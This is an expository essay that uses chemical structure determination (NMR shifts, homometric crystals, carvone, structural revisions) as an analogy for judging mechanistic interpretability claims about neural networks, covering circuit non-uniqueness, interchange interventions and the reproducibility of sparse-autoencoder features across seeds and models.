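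Before Zhong and colleagues' work, the candidates for a Pizza network would have included the Clock and perhaps ordinary addition with carrying. A calculation like DP4 would have given the Clock nearly 100%, because the network plainly uses circles and does not carry. That would have repeated the mistake made with littordial F, where chemists settled the general skeleton too early. Zhong and colleagues avoided it by checking, as DP5 does, whether the candidate fitted well enough on its own. The Clock did not, and the misfit led them to an algorithm that nobody had proposed for this task, although it uses school trigonometry. So known mathematics does not strictly limit the candidates, but the researchers had to notice the poor fit before they looked for a new one.

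### A hypothesis as a forward model

The formulas for the Clock and the Pizza are forward models in the chemist's sense, since each predicts numbers that researchers can compare with measurements. Most hypotheses about larger networks are less specific. They name some intermediate quantities and where the network holds them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called the interchange intervention to get predictions from these hypotheses.

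Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activations of that group, which should represent 9. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and scores the hypothesis by the share of outputs that match its predictions.

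This is a demanding test. If the group held only the second number, for instance, the output would be 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. The test is also more exact than the chemist's forward model. A calculated shift is an approximation even when the structure is right, but a researcher can work out exactly what a hypothesised algorithm predicts and run the altered network without measurement error. A mismatch therefore means that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, or places a quantity in the wrong part of the network.

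The prediction must also be specific enough to distinguish the candidates. If a researcher replaces the representation of one number in a modular-addition network, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both predict the sum with the new number. A researcher who checks only the final answer after this interchange intervention cannot tell the two apart, however many pairs of inputs they try. They also have to compare the scores, just as a chemist has to compare the shifts of the two esters.

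A hypothesis about an intermediate sum does not specify where the network stores it, so researchers try many groups of neurons and keep the one with the highest score. If the network is large and the search is flexible, one group may score well by chance. Chemists have a similar freedom when they decide which peak belongs to which atom, but a molecule has only a few dozen atoms, and chemists had the same freedom when they measured the typical errors.

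Suppose a hypothesis about a language model predicts the output in 85% of interchanges. That score could correspond to an error of 1.5 ppm, which is normal for a correct structure, or to an error of 15 ppm, which would rule the structure out. Howarth and Goodman could tell normal errors from disqualifying ones because they had tens of thousands of errors from molecules whose structures they knew. Interpretability researchers have no comparable record of how correct hypotheses about language models score. They can rank the hypotheses they have thought of, but without such a record they cannot yet say how probable the best one is.

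## Whether different mechanisms can produce the same evidence

Even a perfect score would not distinguish a hypothesis from a rival that also scored perfectly. In chemistry, too, different structures sometimes give the same data, but chemists know when most of these cases occur and what to measure next to tell the structures apart.

### Structures that one measurement confuses

Carvone is a small molecule with two mirror-image forms. One smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, yet their NMR spectra in an ordinary solvent are identical. The distances between atoms are the same in both forms, so each nucleus has equivalent surroundings. Receptors in the nose respond differently to the two forms because the receptors are themselves handed, much as a left glove fits only the left hand. Chemists can use the same principle by combining the compound with a reagent of a single handedness, which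 turns the mirror images into diastereomers with different spectra.

In X-ray crystallography, two different arrangements of atoms occasionally produce the same diffraction pattern. The pattern records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the phases of the scattered waves, meaning how their crests line up. Without the phases, the pattern gives only the separations between pairs of atoms, and the crystallographer has to find an arrangement that has those separations. Crystallographers call different arrangements with the same separations homometric.

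A hypothetical one-dimensional crystal has a repeating unit of eight evenly spaced positions, numbered 0 to 7, with identical atoms in four of them. Because the unit repeats, an atom at position 5 is only three steps from the atom at position 0 in the next unit.

| Filled positions | Gaps between neighbours | Separations between all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
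| 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 |

The gaps show that these are different crystals, since no shift or reflection turns one into the other. They have the same pair separations, so they give the same pattern however accurately one measures it. In 1930, Linus Pauling and a colleague found that two arrangements of the metal atoms in a real crystal, the mineral bixbyite, fitted the X-ray data equally well. They chose one by considering the distances to the oxygen atoms.

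Infrared spectroscopy misses some vibrations, such as the one in which both oxygens of carbon dioxide move outwards at the same time. Raman spectroscopy, which measures how molecules change the frequency of scattered light, detects that one. tubhyam.dev's *The Spectral Inverse Problem* explains that no vibration of a molecule with a centre of symmetry shows up in both kinds of spectrum, so for these molecules measuring the second always adds information. A few highly symmetrical molecules also have vibrations that neither method detects. It is still a conjecture that the two spectra together determine the structure in nearly all other cases.

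Until chemists have made the extra measurement, they can simply report carvone without saying which form it is.

### Harmless rewritings and rival computations

Neural networks have an ambiguity that matters even less. Many of them use the ReLU function, r(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two changes to the weights leave the output the same for every input x:

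Swapping two neurons: a·r(ux) + b·r(vx) = b·r(vx) + a·r(ux)

Rescaling a neuron: a·r(ux) = (a/c)·r(cux), for any c > 0

The result would not count as a new mechanism, just as ethyl acetate drawn from right to left is not a new compound. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) allows for this by defining a question about a network as identifiable if exactly one explanation fits best, apart from symmetries that researchers have agreed beforehand to ignore.

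Explanations are incompatible when they posit different computations. A standard small example is XOR, a function of two inputs, A and B, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One logic circuit for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 when both conditions are true. Another computes "only A" and "only B", and outputs 1 when either is true.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
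|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell from the inputs and outputs which method a network uses, but we should be able to tell from the intermediate values if we can read every activation. When exactly one input is 1, "A or B" and "not both" are both 1 whichever input it is, while the values of "only A" and "only B" show which input is 1.

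### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They ran each circuit with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate consistent with the neuron's activations. One neuron can be consistent with several gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.25 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 0.75. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8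 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values, scoring each placement with interchange interventions. After they discarded redundant placements, 159 had a perfect score, including several for each algorithm. The test had therefore confirmed two different algorithms in the same network.

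They then trained many more networks on single logic gates and varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer. These are the median numbers of explanations, leaving out networks in which the search found none:

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first, then interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first, then placements | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers only had time to test circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

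These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. If a circuit works, adding a connection that has no effect gives a second working circuit, and both count. Some interpretations are also very similar. In one XOR network, neurons P and Q feed into the output neuron, and two interpretations differ only in whether that output is "not P" or "Q and not P". These gates give different answers only when P and Q are both off. Both interpretations assign the same gates to P and Q, with P off only when exactly one input is on and Q off only when both are, so this never happens on its own. A researcher could force both neurons off and see which prediction holds, much as a chemist adds a handed reagent. But this would settle only one pair out of tens of thousands, and it would not decide between the two algorithms that both passed the intervention test.

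The intervention test also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex translation can match any network to any algorithm. They demonstrated this with indirect object identification, a task in which a language model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". With a flexible enough translation, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the test for an algorithm that solves this task.

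Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, but the test then depends on networks storing information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always do so. The complexity of the translation is still somewhat informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed.

### Rival circuits in language models

The sentence about John and Mary is also the usual test case for circuits in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used it on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, even with the rest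 of the model set to zero. Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Ranking one name above another is an easy standard, though, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections from which to build a circuit that does so. Chen and colleagues also tried a different search method with a stricter standard, which required a circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words. The least similar pair of circuits then overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% under the easier standard. The researchers think the extra shared connections support the model's general output rather than this task. Even so, measuring more of the output ruled out many of the rival circuits.

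The model also depends on some routes more than the low overlap suggests. One circuit of three connections, running from the input through the first layer and a single attention head to the output, chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons small enough to test completely. Three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases the model then preferred the answer to the first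 step, Simba. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

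The models may still have only one mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so if a group's total effect is more than twice the effect needed to change the answer, one can often split the group into two parts that are each strong enough to change it. The results fit this explanation, since separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

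A related experiment shows how a group of neurons can look important for the wrong reason. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, which a comparison with random neurons cannot reveal, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

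### How much depends on the analyst

Researchers also have to choose how to search for a circuit and how to score it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for the documentation that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. Mahale tested 15,840 combinations of seven kinds of choice on GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, using only options from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each usable circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

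The main result is the share of pairs of analyses that give different statements. If six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 53%. Mahale's figure was 73.2%. The two most common statements attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1% of analyses) and late layers (28.5%).

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information about where the behaviour happens, but a regulator could not rely on it.

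Many of the circuits were also poor. A third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were correct about half the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Disagreement among these small circuits is weak evidence about whether good explanations are unique, but the results do show that standard tools with defensible settings often return circuits that explain nothing.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They studied induction, the copying of a repeated sequence, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They extracted 75 circuits, some using random sequences of common words and others using random sequences of rarer words. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared only 37% of their connections, but two circuits for words of the same frequency shared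 only 39%, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies common and rare words by different mechanisms.

They then tested what the circuits do. Connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency helped 81% to 97% as much with the other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal states between common and rare words worked as well as swapping them between words of the same frequency.

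To check whether these tests could miss a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for looking up a memorised answer. They used ablations to confirm that the rules relied on different components. The circuits overlapped by only 21%, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the separation is this clear.

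Mahale disputes that the same reassurance applies to GPT-2 small. If all the circuits there expressed one mechanism, they should get the same sentences right and wrong, but their agreement was barely above chance (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect). However, even good circuits can make unrelated errors, and many of Mahale's were not good. Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but this is also weak evidence, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The shared connections and the exchange of internal states are better evidence for a single copying mechanism in Pythia, but they don't show that the circuits for the two-name task also share one.

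### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. On this view, two different circuits that meet this standard are both useful, and researchers don't need to ask which is the true one. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this view played a part. Critics argued that a method for locating variables in a network might work by activating pathways that the network does not normally use. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still allowed prediction and control.

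The opposing view is that if incompatible explanations pass every test, the tests have not identified a mechanism. Two explanations can agree on every input researchers have tried and disagree on the next one, and people usually want an explanation because they can't try every input. This should worry pragmatists too, because some uses depend on which explanation is right. A chemist who wants carvone's boiling point does not need to know which form is in the flask, but a manufacturer of spearmint gum does. The pragmatic view therefore works only for uses in which the rival explanations make the same predictions, and researchers can check that only if they know what those explanations are.

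*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries to combine the two views. It accepts that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. But once researchers have chosen which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, the network determines which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, as a chemist would report two isomers that the evidence cannot distinguish.

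The paper also recommends different remedies depending on why many explanations fit. If it is because researchers have only observed the network, limiting the permitted forms of explanation can help. If it is because several pathways are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions. Preferring simple explanations does not always settle the choice, since two equally simple ones may remain.

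Another reply is that the rivals may be the same explanation in different detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing whole families of networks instead of single circuits. Sun and Toneva alter the components outside a network's circuit to produce variants that should have the same mechanism. They do the same with another network and compare the activations. If a network's own variants resemble it no more closely than the other network does, the two networks probably share a mechanism. The method gives a score between 0 and 1 and does not require researchers to identify the mechanism.

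They tested it on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had written six algorithms for this by hand, four that sort the list and two that count. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting algorithm compared with a counting one scored 0.01, so the score reflects broad similarities as well as exact matches. On the task with the two names, earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The scores fit those findings, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But the method needs to know which components lie outside the circuit, and for language models that information comes from the same kind of circuit search that gives conflicting results.

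Rival mechanisms can always be made to match by describing them more coarsely, but the coarser description may explain less. The two ways of building XOR share only the description "computes XOR", which we already knew from the inputs and outputs. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits share a more informative description, that the model finds the earlier occurrence of the words and repeats what came next. This omits which connections carry the information, but it still rules out looking up a memorised answer. The premise that different structures give different data clearly fails for lists of connections. It may hold for mechanisms described at the level of "find and copy", though the evidence so far comes from simple tasks in models of modest size.

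## Whether an assignment made in one sample holds in another

When a researcher has identified a mechanism such as "find and copy" in one network, it is unclear how much of that work carries over to another. Chemists face less of this uncertainty because much of an assignment holds even in compounds that nobody has measured.

### Why chemists can reuse an assignment

All molecules of ethyl acetate have the same atoms joined in the same way, so a second bottle gives the same spectrum under the same conditions. An assignment can carry over to a different compound only because a hydrogen's shift depends mostly on the few atoms nearest to it. An oxygen atom's pull on the electrons around a hydrogen weakens with each bond between the two atoms. A CH2 group between a methyl group and an ester oxygen therefore absorbs at nearly the same frequency whatever is at the far end of the molecule.

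This is why chemists can add up increments, as in Shoolery's rule. A similar table, Sapienza University of Rome's *Curphy-Morrison Additivity Constants for Proton NMR*, also counts groups one carbon further away. Its worked example is a hydrogen on a carbon that carries a benzene ring and a bromine atom, with a second bromine on the next carbon:

1.55 + 0.95 + 2.20 + 0.25 = 4.95 ppm

The base value for a CH group is 1.55 ppm. The ring adds 0.95, the nearer bromine 2.20 and the further one 0.25, which gives a predicted shift of 4.95 ppm. The measured shift is 5.00 ppm, so the error is 0.05 ppm. A bromine one bond further away has about a ninth of the effect.

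Computer programs use the same principle without a formula. *Ask Ernö*, a tool for predicting proton spectra, describes a hydrogen's surroundings by the atoms within a set number of bonds. It finds hydrogens with the same surroundings in compounds with known spectra and predicts the median of their shifts. *Building blocks for automated elucidation of metabolites* tested a version that starts with six layers of neighbours and drops the outermost layer, one at a time, until it finds a match. Its average error was 0.154 ppm, the lowest of the methods tested. This surprised the researchers, because the method ignores how the molecule is arranged in space.

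Such programs can also show where a prediction is weak. *An NMR Database for Organic and Organometallic Compounds* gives the example of a ferrocene, an iron compound, that is not in the database. Most of its carbon atoms match those of known ferrocenes out to four layers of neighbours, but one matches only out to two, so the program attaches a warning to that atom's predicted shift.

A table of neighbouring groups fails to predict a hydrogen's chemical shift when a group many bonds away is close in space, or when the solvent changes the shift. The electrons in a benzene ring set up a magnetic field that shields any hydrogen above the face of the ring, and benzene used as a solvent has the same effect. The methyl group next to the carbonyl in ethyl acetate appears at about 2.05 ppm in chloroform but at about 1.65 ppm in benzene, well outside the usual range for such a group, even though its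 neighbours are the same in both solvents. Chemists therefore record the solvent and compare spectra taken in the same one.

### Retraining the dictionary on the same network

A mechanism in one copy of a trained network is in every other copy, because the copies are exact. If the network is trained again, the mechanism may not reappear, because training begins from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed, and a different seed leads to different weights.

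The easiest test is to retrain only the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and keep the network fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the 32,768 features of one SAE with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. Each feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for writing them back. A pair counted as shared if the two features' reading directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their writing directions did too. This allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

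A chemist who analyzes the same spectrum twice expects to find the same functional groups, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model and data can find different features. When Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia, changing only the random seed, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another SAE responded to a few characters inside a longer word.

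Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average is higher partly because they compared only the writing directions and used smaller dictionaries, which overlap more.

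The unstable features also matter less. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features from one SAE cover much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they aren't simply noise. In the same way, two surveyors could each record the position of every tree in a field while using axes that point in different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

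More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, yet automatic feature labels could still get high scores. Whether a feature recurs is therefore a better check on it than whether its label is plausible.

Checking whether an SAE's features also appear in another SAE is a stricter test than checking how well it reconstructs activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features matched by a standard like Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

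Two features can also point in the same direction but affect the output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed matched features from image-recognition networks, one at a time, and compared the effects on the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs.

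A formula shows why direction alone can mislead. At the layer where the researcher removes the features, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activity matches from place to place in the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The limit of half the size becomes 0.25 when squared. Two features of equal strength (r = 1) with almost the same direction (c = 0.98) but a ρ of only 0.7 give 2 − 2 × 0.98 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is far over that limit. The formula gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs in the main test, so researchers can use it to screen matches with little computation before they measure the output.

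### Retraining the network itself

A second network trained on the same data with the same design but a new random seed is a closer counterpart of a second sample. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs, with 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest. They compared attention heads by which tokens each head draws on. In one eight-layer design, first-layer heads had nearly perfect counterparts in the other networks (a similarity of 1.0), but the average similarity fell to about 0.70 in the fifth layer.

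Training with a form of weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made the attention heads of deeper models more alike across seeds and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. The residual stream, the combined signal to which the heads add their outputs, varied less than the heads did. But Bali and colleagues measured its similarity across networks in a way that ignores rotations, so it could look stable even if every network used different coordinates.

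*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) provides evidence that different networks use different coordinates. McCann applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one Pythia-70M network to others trained from different seeds. In every case, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the activations of each pair of networks. With this correction, the SAE worked almost as well on the second network as an SAE does on the network it was trained on.

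Chemists also put instruments on a common scale, but they do it by dividing by one known number, the spectrometer's frequency. A rotation in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, which a researcher has to fit again for every pair of networks. Good reconstruction after the rotation is also weak evidence that individual features match, since few of them did in Ghosh and colleagues' small SAEs. The result does show that two networks can look unrelated even when they hold much the same information.

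### Circuits that recur and circuits that identify a task

A useful assignment has to recur in the right samples and be absent from the wrong ones. The carbonyl band is useful because it appears in simple esters but not in simple alcohols. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for both properties in five language models, using six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts that seemed most important. The parts selected in at least half of the examples made up the task's circuit.

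The consistency measure was how much of the selection for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. The specificity measure compared the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit was removed with the accuracy lost when other tasks' circuits were removed.

| Parts of the model | Share of each example's selection in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
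|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large parts recur mainly because the model needs many of them for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were whole blocks of neurons. Finding them does little to identify the task, just as finding carbon does little to identify an organic compound. Single neurons are much more specific, but few of them recur from one example to the next. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could change the same answer, which suggests one reason. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like single neurons, in that they were specific but few recurred.

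Li and Subramani found that the choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did. They used two standard methods to estimate the importance of a model's parts. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of large parts overlapped by 0.23, measured as shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with one of these methods, overlapped by 0.56. If a researcher finds the same circuit in two places, some of the agreement may therefore come from the method.

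A single task may also involve several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers found separate circuits for variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants, where it often failed. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, though arithmetic had no such pairs.

The most encouraging evidence again comes from copying a repeated sequence. Makou and colleagues repeated their search for connections on three independent samples for each word frequency. In the three smallest Pythia models, 60% to 82% of the connections common to all word frequencies appeared in all three searches, compared with only 1% of the connections specific to one frequency.

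### Geometry shared across model families

Models of different designs have no parts in common to match, but researchers can compare which texts each model treats as similar. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, did this with the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. The Fisher–Rao distance between the probabilities p after one text and q after another is

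d = 2 arccos(Σ √(p_i q_i))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens i. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after one text, and 0.9 and 0.1 after another, the sum is 0.894 and the distance is 0.93. Identical probabilities give a distance of 0. A list of texts therefore gives each model a table of distances, and Picozzi compared the rank order of the distances between models.

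Across ten models from several families, including some non-transformers, the average rank correlation was 0.88. For distances between activations in the middle layers, it was 0.62. Picozzi also trained a probe on one model to sort texts into eight categories of meaning. The probe was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 72% on the model it was trained on and 12.5% by chance.

This is strong evidence that language models share something, but the 0.88 describes their outputs. Models that predict the same language well have to give similar probabilities, however they compute them. Picozzi's experiments with invented languages support this reading, since the geometry changed with the language but hardly changed with the network's design. A Clock network and a Pizza network that both gave the right sums with near certainty would have almost the same output geometry. The same doubt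 applies to the susceptibility clusters that persisted in larger Pythia models.

### Matching training states across runs

Researchers can use one network's measurements to interpret another only if the same measurement means the same thing in both. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong saved checkpoints of each network at several points in training. From each checkpoint, one copy continued training as usual, while another had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps. The response was the difference between their losses on test problems after 500 steps.

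The response was highly reproducible when Truong repeated the experiment with different batches of training data. Excluding differences between whole runs, 93% of the variance came from differences between checkpoints and 7% from the choice of batches.

Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 descriptors of a checkpoint, such as the size of the gradient and how widely the activations spread. Within a run, the descriptors predicted part of the response that the losses and the size of the weights did not, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 on runs left out of the fitting.

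The harder test was to find, for each checkpoint, a partner from a different run that would respond in the same way. Matching on the descriptors as well as the losses and the size of the weights reduced the difference between partners' responses by 16.1%, but a placebo did nearly as well. For the placebo, Truong kept the part of each descriptor that the losses and the size of the weights could predict, and shuffled the rest between runs. Over 100 shuffles, the median improvement was 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles equalled or beat the real descriptors.

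To find out what the test could detect, Truong added an artificial signal to the descriptors. The test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real descriptors. Truong concludes that the negative result is probably not due to an insensitive test, at least for signals that strong. But the test could easily have missed a signal as weak as the real one. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong common scale between runs, though a weak one remains possible.

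The evidence also covers only one task, one small design, one kind of disturbance and one set of descriptors, all judged at 500 steps. Nobody has independently repeated the positive within-run result. The response to the disturbance concerns how training will continue, which does not necessarily reveal the algorithm a network is using.

### What a researcher can carry over

Shared geometry has the best support, since it holds across model families, but it helps least in assigning a mechanism. The evidence for shared features is mixed. About half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs recur reliably when the network stays the same, but matching features in a new network requires at least a fitted rotation. Evidence for shared mechanisms is mostly limited to simple cases such as induction, which appeared in all four versions of the small model that Baker and colleagues trained.

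A chemical shift depends mostly on nearby atoms, so chemists can predict which assignments will hold in a new compound. They also know that an assignment may not hold when the surrounding atoms match only two layers out. Interpretability has no comparable principle yet. A researcher who knows a circuit in one model has a good idea of what to look for in another, but has to test it there from the beginning.

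## How chemists confirm a structure, and how often published structures were wrong

Chemists who are unsure whether an assignment holds in a new compound can check it without interpreting the compound's spectrum, for example by splitting the ester with alkali. Structure determination once consisted largely of such reactions and could take years, according to *Recent trends in the structural revision of natural products* (Chhetri, Lavoie and colleagues, 2018). Today chemists start with spectra and confirm the structure mainly with a reference standard, by crystallography or by total synthesis.

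### What each check rules out

A chemist can compare an unknown with a reference standard without any theory of spectra, by checking whether the two samples behave alike. Agreement in both spectrum and retention time excludes most isomers. But someone must already have the compound, and the structure recorded for it must be correct. Chhetri and colleagues describe the case of TIC10, a drug candidate active against many kinds of cancer cell, whose structure was wrong in a public database. A patent relied on that structure until chemists at Scripps found the error. Before then, a chemist with an unknown sample of TIC10 would have found a perfect match with the standard and still recorded the wrong structure.

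Crystallography works for compounds that nobody has seen before. The chemist grows a crystal and works out from its diffraction pattern where the atoms are. This can show that a proposed structure has the wrong skeleton or the wrong arrangement in space. Electrons interact with matter much more strongly than X-rays do, so electron diffraction can use crystals that are too small for X-rays. Neither method works on compounds that won't crystallise, including many natural products (compounds made by living things).

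A crystal structure looks like a photograph of the molecule, but it is a model fitted to data. The diffraction pattern lacks the phases, so the crystallographer proposes positions for the atoms, calculates the pattern they would give, and adjusts them until it agrees with the measured one. The usual measure of the remaining disagreement is the R factor:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

Here |F_obs| and |F_calc| are the measured and calculated amplitudes of the scattered waves. If three measured amplitudes are 100, 50 and 20 and the model gives 95, 54 and 21, R is 10/170, or about 0.06. A model can contain a mistake and still have a low R. X-rays scatter from electrons, and nitrogen has seven electrons while oxygen has eight, so swapping one atom for the other changes the calculated pattern only slightly. Chhetri and colleagues cite diazonamide B as a compound for which crystallography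 led to the wrong bonding.

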